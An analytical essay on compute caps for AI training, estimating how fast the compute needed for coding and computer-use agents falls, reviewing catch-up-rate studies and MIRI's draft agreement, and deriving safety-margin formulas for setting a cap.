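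Scaffolds matter here too. In *OS-Symphony* (2026), a new scaffold raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 31.7 to 45.3 percent on OSWorld-Verified. A stronger reason for doubt is that small computer-use agents do badly on unfamiliar tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested several agents on new desktop tasks:

| Model | Reported OSWorld-Verified score | Success on OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% |
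| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 68.3% |

Two other new benchmarks gave similar results. In *MyPCBench* (2026), which has 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B completed 7.6 percent of the tasks perfectly and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4 percent. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that the larger MiniMax M3 scored 75.2 percent on OSWorld but 28.9 percent on the new test. The best open-weight model scored 55.1 percent on the new test, although some open-weight models had passed 80 percent on OSWorld.

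The small agents probably learned OSWorld's programs and task types rather than general computer use. Among the open models, Kimi K2.6 is the best evidence that a model could learn general computer use with less than 10^25 FLOP of training. The first base model in its family took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, but Moonshot's later training may have brought the total to 10^25 or more. Neither the small agents nor Kimi K2.6 shows that a reliable computer-use agent can be trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at that level could still have some effect on office work, even though it has lost most of its effect on coding.

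### The caps that coding agents now fit under

When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill in September 2026, coding agents trained with less than its limit of 10^25 FLOP had existed for at least 16 months. That month, Vals AI listed Qwen 3.8 27B at 86.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and the August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 96.4 percent. V4-Pro's pre-training took just under 10^25 FLOP.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP that Miotti recommended in 2023 would have blocked coding agents for less than two years, since Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B came in under it in July 2025. MIRI's draft has the same main limit, but its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training might have stopped Qwen3-Coder-Next. That model has 3.9 billion active parameters, so training it on about 4.3 trillion tokens takes 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba used "trillions" of tokens in the stage after pre-training. Whether the limit would have stopped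 the model depends on the exact number of tokens and on whether inspectors counted that stage as post-training.

All of these agents took more than 10^23 FLOP in total to train. Qwen3-Coder-Next took at least about three times that much, Laguna XS.2 at least five times, and even Olmedo's much weaker 1.7B mini-coder nearly four times.

Like Together AI's 4B agent, most of the models that set the dates for 10^24 FLOP were trained with help from larger models that such a cap would have prohibited. Alibaba used Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B to record agent sessions for Qwen3-Coder-Next and to turn messy web pages into clean training text. The cleaning alone raised the score on EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems, from 54 to 63 percent. With 35 billion active parameters, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B would reach 10^24 FLOP after less than 5 trillion training tokens, so Alibaba could hardly have built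 it under such a cap. Laguna XS.2 is only a partial exception. Poolside trained it from scratch, but its training text included synthetic data and its post-training began with imitation. If governments had enforced a cap of 10^24 FLOP from 2023, small coding agents would probably have arrived later.

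## Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall in general

The compute needed to score 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified fell by a factor of about 30 a year, and the compute needed to score 70 percent fell even faster. Those figures are for a single skill, and published estimates for AI capabilities in general range from a factor of about 3 to 60 a year. A factor of about 10 is the most reasonable figure for setting a cap, though a regulator should also check the results at 3 and 20.

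### The catch-up rate

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the least training compute needed for an already reached capability falls each year. If the first model to reach some score took C₀ FLOP, and t years later another model matches it with C₁, then:

catch-up rate = (C₀ ÷ C₁)^(1/t)

For example, a fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in 18 months is a rate of 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6 a year. Many researchers give a halving time instead:

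halving time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (catch-up rate)

The compute requirement halves every 7.6 months at a catch-up rate of 3, every 3.6 months at a rate of 10, and every two months at a rate of 60.

Progress at the frontier is how much the best models improve because of better methods, which is different from the catch-up rate. Researchers usually express it through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some earlier date. If methods have become five times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but most of that growth comes from better chips and more spending, so this is not a catch-up rate of 10.

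Frontier progress is hard to measure because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with today's compute, and nobody has done those training runs. Researchers can estimate the catch-up rate from models' release dates, scores and training compute alone. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer who is behind knows that the goal is achievable and can use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach the larger model's level but doesn't help developers get far beyond it.

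*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to scale. Improvements shared by the whole field cut compute requirements 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or roughly 3.4-fold a year. But the least compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell much more, 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. Spread over the full two and a half years, those falls are about 5-fold and 36-fold a year.

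The larger figures reflect differences between developers and between individual models. Even within one company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match models at the 90th percentile. A cap has to account for the most efficient developer, so the average improvement across the field is too low to base it on.

### Statistical estimates

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an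 interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6. The estimate covers only pre-training and its data end before reasoning models appeared, so it probably understates how fast compute requirements fall for recent models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include more recent progress. They began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

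C = k × log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year:

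e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The larger Llama 3.1 models gained less from their extra compute, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1 to 50. Estimating k from all the models at once gave a rate of about 3, and fitting capability to compute and release date in a single regression gave 20. Including distilled models made little difference, giving a rate of 5.

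### Scher's lines through the most efficient models

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, measured the catch-up rate more directly in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks.

His treatment of models scoring at least 20 on the index shows how the method works. There were 51 of them in his data, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, which scored 21.5. Moving forward in time, he kept a model only if it had reached 20 with less compute than every model before it. Eight models remained, the last from July 2025. He plotted the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fitted a straight line, which fell by 0.934 orders of magnitude a year:

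10^0.934 ≈ 8.6

At this level, the compute requirement therefore fell 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold over the 28 months.

Scher repeated this for index scores from 5 to 60, in steps of 5. The rates ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. He also took a weighted average of the slopes, giving more weight to the levels he trusted more and none to those above 45. This gave 57× a year, rounded to "60×" in his title. After considering other research, he settled on 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

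The rate of 30,000 comes from the models that scored at least 45. The line at that level starts with Grok-3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with about a fourteenth of the compute. As Scher acknowledges, methods did not improve that much in a week. Leaving out this level reduces the average, weighted as he weights it, from 57 to about 25. The median barely changes, so it is the better summary of his results.

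As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Scher added 10 percent for post-training:

1.1 × 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

By the same method, training Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh of the older model's compute, and it beat that model when allowed to reason before answering. This implies a catch-up rate of about 47× a year. The two models were also very close in capability before post-training, so long reasoning does not account for the whole saving.

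### The estimates side by side

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho estimated that compute requirements fall by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, counting all training compute. He calls the evidence shoddy but thinks it is unlikely to be a coincidence that several approaches point to rapid progress. One of his examples is gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than GPT-3 on a knowledge test and which he believes used the same training compute. That comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

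| Estimate | Basis | Fall per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale and Llama families | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 months |
| Scher, median | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 across levels | 3.0 months |
| Scher, weighted average | The same models | 57 | – | 2.1 months |
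| Scher, overall judgment | His results and other research | 20 | 2–200 | 2.8 months |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Review of the evidence | 10 | 2–50 | 3.6 months |

### Objections to the fast estimates

Scher fitted each line to only two to eight models. To see how much this matters, he refitted each line with one model removed at a time. For models scoring at least 20, the rate stayed between about 8 and 33. For those scoring at least 10, where the line had only three models, it ranged from 1.2 to 10 million. Errors in the compute figures can also distort the lines, because a model whose compute is underestimated looks efficient and is more likely to be selected. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of 200, largely because of mistakes in Epoch AI's database that Scher later corrected.

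Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, suspected that the results were largely due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods, which makes the two models easy to catch up with. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he still considered the drop in the average significant.

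The missing data on closed models is harder to fix. OpenAI's o1, whose training compute is unknown, probably reached Grok-3's level earlier and with less compute. Including it would make that line less steep. But Shah thinks missing closed models usually bias the estimates downward, because some were probably more efficient than any model in the data.

Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI pointed out that some of the older models' index scores were estimates rather than test results. Scher replied that models from July 2024 onward, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself, gave a similar median of about 17.

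Later models may also score well because developers trained them for the benchmarks, which Scher agreed was an important limitation. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to about a fifth of a year of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training for benchmarks therefore probably doesn't explain most of the measured fall in compute requirements on average. It can matter much more for particular models, such as the small computer-use agents that failed on unfamiliar tasks.

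Shah's remaining objection was that reasoning models save training compute by using more inference compute. Scher replied that running a model usually costs little compared with what a determined user can afford, citing research in which a successful cyberattack cost about $24. Shah thought the cost would matter for the hardest useful tasks. Scher's approach suits a training cap because such a cap leaves developers free to use more inference compute in place of training compute.

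In the Qwen comparison, the trade may not have raised inference compute. The newer model generated about seven times as many tokens on the same benchmarks, 60 million against 8.5 million. But because it has only 3.3 billion active parameters, it used about a third as much compute to generate them as the older model used for its own, not counting attention or processing the input text.

### How Scher's forecast fared

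Scher also forecast how far the compute requirement would fall in one year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, according to his data, scored 65.9 on the index. He predicted that by September 29, 2026, some model trained with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, would score 65. His 80 percent interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a thirteenth as much, with an interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

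The forecast can't be resolved as written, because the index changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the version Scher used ended in December 2025. By his deadline, only three of its ten benchmarks were still in the index, and the company had added harder ones. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, which republishes the company's data, lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9, apparently on version 4.0. LLMBase, which also republishes the data, lists it at 25.4, apparently on version 4.1. The blogger datamager reports that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, so no model scored 65 by then, although the models had improved.

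The original score of 65.9 is also doubtful. Scher describes the old index as an equally weighted average, but the ten benchmark results that LLMBase lists for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp average 57, so his score may be for another version of the model.

Other comparisons provide a rough check on the forecast. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the same score to an Alibaba model released in February 2026, with about 3 billion active parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the open-weight Qwen3.5 35B-A3B at 37 in April 2026, when version 4.0 of its index was in use, compared with 32.9 for DeepSeek's model. On both measures, a much smaller model matched or exceeded DeepSeek's within five months.

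The number of tokens Alibaba used is unknown, so its training compute is too. The 6ND formula gives these possibilities:

| Training tokens | Training FLOP | Fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| 11 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 20-fold |
| 15 trillion, as for Qwen3-Coder-Next's base model | 2.7 × 10^23 | 14-fold |
| 36 trillion, as for Qwen3 | 6.5 × 10^23 | 6-fold |
| 106 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | 2-fold |

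The true figure probably falls within both forecasters' intervals. Scher's central forecast would be correct only if Alibaba had used at most 11 trillion tokens, which would be low by its recent standards, or if someone released a more efficient model before the deadline. A 6-fold to 14-fold fall is more likely for this model, not counting the compute for its reinforcement learning. Future forecasts could use the Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which estimates general capability across the company's tests, but they would still need reliable compute figures.

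### Evidence for slower rates

Some researchers find much less progress at a fixed amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores normally attainable with a given amount of pre-training (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*). On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. Mertens and colleagues also found faster shared progress in mathematics than in general knowledge, with a factor of 11 compared with 7.5 over the same period. Coding probably resembles mathematics in this respect, since its answers are also easy to check.

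The February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to core learning algorithms have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and better choices of model size and data. One of its examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2, seven years later, for about a 600th of the cost. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP required, by a combined factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year. This breakdown is a guess, and GPT-2 is far less capable than any useful agent, but it shows how cost can fall much more than FLOP.

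Prices give another low estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that cost fell 3.2-fold a year. But running costs are only indirect evidence about training, since a developer can lower them by spending more on training a small model.

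Ho's own figure may also be too high for some purposes. In an earlier paper, he assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, whose work on time horizons also separates compute from methods, argued that this assumption could bias estimates in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, which Ho calls potentially devastating.

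AI systems that help with research could make compute requirements fall faster, but METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear sign of this in the public records it examined. Progress in training nanoGPT (a small language model) and image classifiers for the CIFAR-10 benchmark had not visibly accelerated by August 2026, although AI had contributed to some of the records. Companies' private methods may have improved faster.

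### Choosing a rate for a cap

A rate for setting a cap has to include every method that lets a developer reach the same competence with less training compute, whether the saving comes from a new algorithm, cleaner text or a larger model's answers. The essay's distinction between algorithms and data is therefore no reason to choose a low rate. The usual figure of 3 is too low because it leaves out post-training.

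The thirtyfold and faster falls in coding are too fast to use as a general rate, because part of each came from a one-time switch to models built mainly for coding. Scher's weighted average of 57 depends too much on models that matched Grok-3. His median of 16 is better supported, but it comes from benchmark scores and from the most efficient models, some of which may look efficient because of errors in the data.

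A rate of 10 lies between these figures and the slower estimates. It is Ho's best guess and roughly the median that Ho and colleagues find when they trace individual capability levels as Scher does. The small Qwen model's probable 6-fold to 14-fold saving is consistent with this rate, but is only one case. All these rates come from years when developers could keep building larger models, so they might not persist under a cap.

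*The Closing Window* (2026) uses a range of 3- to 60-fold per year and concludes that governments would have to lower compute thresholds as methods improve. A regulator choosing a rate has to decide whether it is worse to allow agents or to forbid other tools. One who mainly wants to prevent agents should plan for a rate of 20 and accept that the cap will forbid more tools. Planning for 3 is riskier. If the true rate is 10, the compute requirement falls 100-fold in two years, and a cap that allowed for only a 9-fold fall would be about 11 times too high.

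## Whether a cap would slow the progress that erodes it

Researchers measured a roughly tenfold yearly fall in compute requirements during a period when the largest training runs also grew about fivefold a year. A cap would stop that growth. If better methods depend on ever larger runs, a cap would slow its own erosion, and a regulator could use a smaller safety margin. The evidence suggests that a cap would cut off some sources of progress, but that developers could still find many of the important methods using runs below the cap.

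### Gains that grow with scale

The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others implies that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looks for the innovations behind that figure. The researchers took a small modern model with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components saved little compute. A better way of encoding each token's position improved efficiency by 44 percent, while newer learning-rate schedules improved it by less than 5 percent. Replacing four components together reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.43 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

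They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At around 10^15 FLOP, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. The advantage grows because the transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. Suppose the reducible part of the error is a × C^−α for the LSTM and b × C^−β for the transformer, where C is training compute. If a transformer needs f times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same error, then:

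f = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain f is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and grows with compute if β is larger. The two measurements imply that it grows by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in compute.

The total gain over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400-fold when extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 91 percent of this comes from two changes, the switch to the transformer (a factor of 846) and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data (a factor of nearly 10). The paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, the period of the earlier estimate.

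Epoch AI points out that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the extrapolation to 10^23 assumes the curves stay straight for another five orders of magnitude. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap.

If the result holds, some of the measured progress came from larger budgets rather than new ideas, and a cap would stop gains of this kind. The paper gives the example of a series of ever larger transformers built with the same methods. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve when measured against ordinary transformers.

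But this objection applies less to the recent catch-up rates than to the older ones. Developers knew about the transformer (2017) and the Chinchilla rule (2022) before GPT-4 came out, so neither can explain why later models matched GPT-4's score with about 150 times less compute. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily.

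Large runs also help researchers find out which ideas work. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Losing large runs would slow progress at the frontier more than progress under a cap. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could still test ideas at that scale, and an idea that works only at 10^26 FLOP would not erode the cap.

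### The compute needed to find an innovation

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement. For each innovation, he adds up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper. The transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Developing a method of training models to predict several tokens at once took the most, 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

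| Limit on total compute for experiments (FLOP) | Innovations within the limit | Share of the 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 | 39% |
| 10^21 | 18 | 50% |
| 10^22 | 24 | 67% |
| 10^23 | 29 | 81% |
| 10^24 | 36 | 100% |

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His limits are also stricter than the proposed caps, because they apply to all of a researcher's experiments together. A cap on single training runs would let a company do as many runs just below the limit as it could afford.

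This is compatible with the evidence on scale. Discovering the transformer took little compute, and most of its benefit came later, when developers used it in much larger training runs.

The catalogue probably understates how much compute research takes. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies did not publish. It also covers only pre-training and counts a minor improvement the same as the transformer. On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to save compute, and a cap would give them more. Barnett suggests that scarcity could lead them toward methods that suit small training runs, which would erode the cap.

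The compute used to develop an innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took negligible compute. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, studied the same question by training models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without certain innovations. Three innovations that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but 1.8 in the larger one. Two changes to the attention mechanism, which they expected to help only at larger scale, made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the efficiency of the larger one. They conclude that limits on hardware could slow progress without stopping it. Their models were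 too small, and too close in size, to show what would happen near any proposed cap.

### Better data

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an attempt to separate the effect of data from that of model design. The researchers combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would suggest.

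A cap would not prevent researchers from filtering a dataset in several ways, training a small model on each version and keeping the version that produces the best model. But the gains may be smaller for larger models, which can learn from good text even when it is mixed with bad. The newer datasets were also mostly better selections from the same web pages, and selection can't improve them forever.

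In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge extends the argument to reinforcement learning, arguing that it works because better data made base models good enough. Developers have also moved from raw web text to synthetic text written for the skills they want. Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example of the savings from imitation. It kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 percent as much compute to train.

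A cap would affect synthetic data more than it would affect filtering, because it would prevent developers from training new, larger teacher models. This is probably the main way a cap would slow its own erosion, given how much the small coding models of 2025 and 2026 depended on larger ones. But the effect would be limited if people could keep using existing large models, as MIRI's draft would allow.

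### Restricting the research itself

MIRI does not expect a cap to last if research continues. Scher and colleagues argue that with steady progress, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, until even home computers became dangerous. A single discovery could also use up years of safety margin, and an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips.

Their draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways of training a model across scattered computers. An international body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest, and no member country could fund, teach or publish the banned part. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal.

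The cap and the research ban would support each other through a whitelist of algorithms. In training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, MIRI would allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If inspectors found a newer one, they would treat it as evidence of illegal research. Anyone who secretly invented a better method could use it undetected only in runs below 10^22 FLOP, where it would have to be 100 times as efficient to match a lawful run at the cap. The whitelist would do less to limit improvements in data, since a cleaner set of text is not a new algorithm. MIRI says only that the agreement would limit these improvements to some extent.

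Enforcement would be difficult. In Barnett's catalogue, 24 of the 36 innovations each took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, so their inventors would not have needed approval for a training run. He knows the hardware used for 21 of them, and about two-thirds of those needed no more computing power than that of sixteen H100 chips, which the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking their employment, placing auditors in high-risk organizations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. The draft also acknowledges that a project to develop a different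 kind of AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers.

The ban would also hold back some science. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and expect their restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI, though they hope the harm outside it will be negligible. General research would be hard to separate from specific research, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may work just as well for a coding agent.

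They cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. It is still unclear whether this violates free speech rights, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question. The scarcity of weapons material also makes leaked nuclear secrets harder to use, whereas anyone with suitable chips could use a leaked training method.

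Another objection is that tracking researchers and chips could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That reply is less persuasive for a tool-only policy, which would impose the same surveillance to prevent much weaker systems. It would also gain less from the whitelist. Freezing methods in 2023 might have kept the compute needed to train useful coding agents above 10^24 FLOP, but a freeze in late 2026 would put the methods behind Qwen3-Coder-Next on the whitelist.

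### AI systems that do the research

AI agents can already run experiments that use far less compute than any proposed cap would allow. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents tried to improve the training of a small language model through five-minute runs, each on one H100 chip. The system accepted seven improvements in 93 runs, while a single agent working on the same code found none in 100. All 93 runs together used at most about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than the original transformer research used. Sixteen H100s could complete more than 4,000 such runs a day.

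However, the teams' best model had only about 0.5 percent less prediction error than the single agent's best. One of the seven "improvements" was just a new measurement of the starting model, and there is no evidence that the others would help in a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

Agents have also begun to do post-training research. *Athanor* (2026) describes four Claude agents, each with eight GPUs, that ran their own experiments on a 4B Qwen model. They used public data, with no teacher model or research advice from humans.

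How much automation would speed up progress depends on whether extra researchers can make up for limited compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on AI companies and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, research labor can readily replace compute, so automated researchers could speed up progress without more chips. The other model assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which keep growing. In that model, labor and compute are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers add little without extra compute.

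In the second case, a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would stop full-scale experiments from needing more and more compute, and a company that kept its chips could run many of them. A cap on training could therefore weaken the compute bottleneck that would otherwise slow automated research, unless governments also limited the total supply of chips.

Other bottlenecks would remain. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to strongly restrain automated research, but doesn't rule out a rapid acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow such an acceleration but not prevent it. Large numbers of agents could also filter and test datasets.

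Even a modest acceleration matters for a cap. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year, a tenfold safety margin lasts one year. If automated research doubles the speed of progress, requirements fall 100-fold a year and the same margin lasts six months. If losing larger runs and teacher models halves the speed instead, the margin lasts two years.

Automated research would also undermine the ban meant to protect the cap. Inspectors can interview a few thousand people, but interviews can't show them what copies of a downloaded model are working on. The draft mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues say controlling what existing models do would require more invasive measures. They considered the focus on training acceptable because models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially. By October 2026, METR thought AI had probably driven much of a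 twofold acceleration at Anthropic. An agreement that began after that would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

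## Calculating the safety margin and how long each cap would hold

Suppose that in October 2024 a regulator had wanted to stop anyone from training an agent as good as the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the next two years. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year, the cap would have had to be around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than Anthropic probably used. If they fall threefold a year, a cap of about 2 × 10^23 FLOP would have been low enough. Both are well below the lowest proposed cap on total training compute.

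### The formula

The calculation divides the onset compute by everything that could let a developer reach the same competence with less:

cap = onset compute ÷ (E × G × r^t)

The whole divisor is the safety margin. E allows for error in the estimate of onset compute. G is the elicitation factor, the compute-equivalent gain that people may still get from a trained model through better scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning. The catch-up rate is r, and t is the number of years from the release of the first agent to the date when the cap may fail.

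The period t starts when the agent appears, not when the law takes effect. MIRI expects its draft agreement to take one or two years to come into force, so a cap with t = 2 could expire on the day it became binding.

Logarithms turn the formula into a subtraction. In base 10, each unit is one order of magnitude:

log cap = log (onset compute) − log E − log G − t × log r

For the main case, take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP as the onset compute and 2.2 for E, which is the average error Epoch AI found when it estimated compute from benchmark scores. For G, take 10. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about one order of magnitude for future post-training gains, although they had reporting thresholds in mind. With a catch-up rate of 10 and two years:

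25.56 − 0.34 − 1 − 2 = 22.22, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

| Catch-up rate | Fall in two years | Safety margin | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9-fold | 200 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 100-fold | 2,200 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| 20 | 400-fold | 8,800 | 4 × 10^21 |

These caps are an original illustration, and no regulator has proposed them. All three would have outlawed GPT-3. Under a cap of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train a model with a billion parameters on about 2.7 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler (2024) called even a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP very cautious. They wanted a threshold to trigger reporting, model evaluations and risk assessments, not to forbid training.

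### What the catch-up rate already includes

The main case probably counts some gains twice. Researchers measure catch-up rates by comparing the scores of finished models, and those scores already reflect post-training. Some of the models also reason at length before answering, so the rates include part of the gain from inference compute. When a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute, so the compute requirement appears to fall. A regulator who then adds a tenfold elicitation factor for the same techniques allows for them twice.

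How much overlap there is depends on the rate. Epoch AI's review points out that the 2024 estimate of about 3 covers only pre-training, whereas the later estimates include some post-training gains. Ho's best guess of 10 is meant to cover all training compute. So there are two more consistent ways to do the calculation:

- With a rate of 3 and a tenfold elicitation factor, the two-year cap is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.
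- With a rate of 10 and no elicitation factor, it is 1.6 × 10^23.

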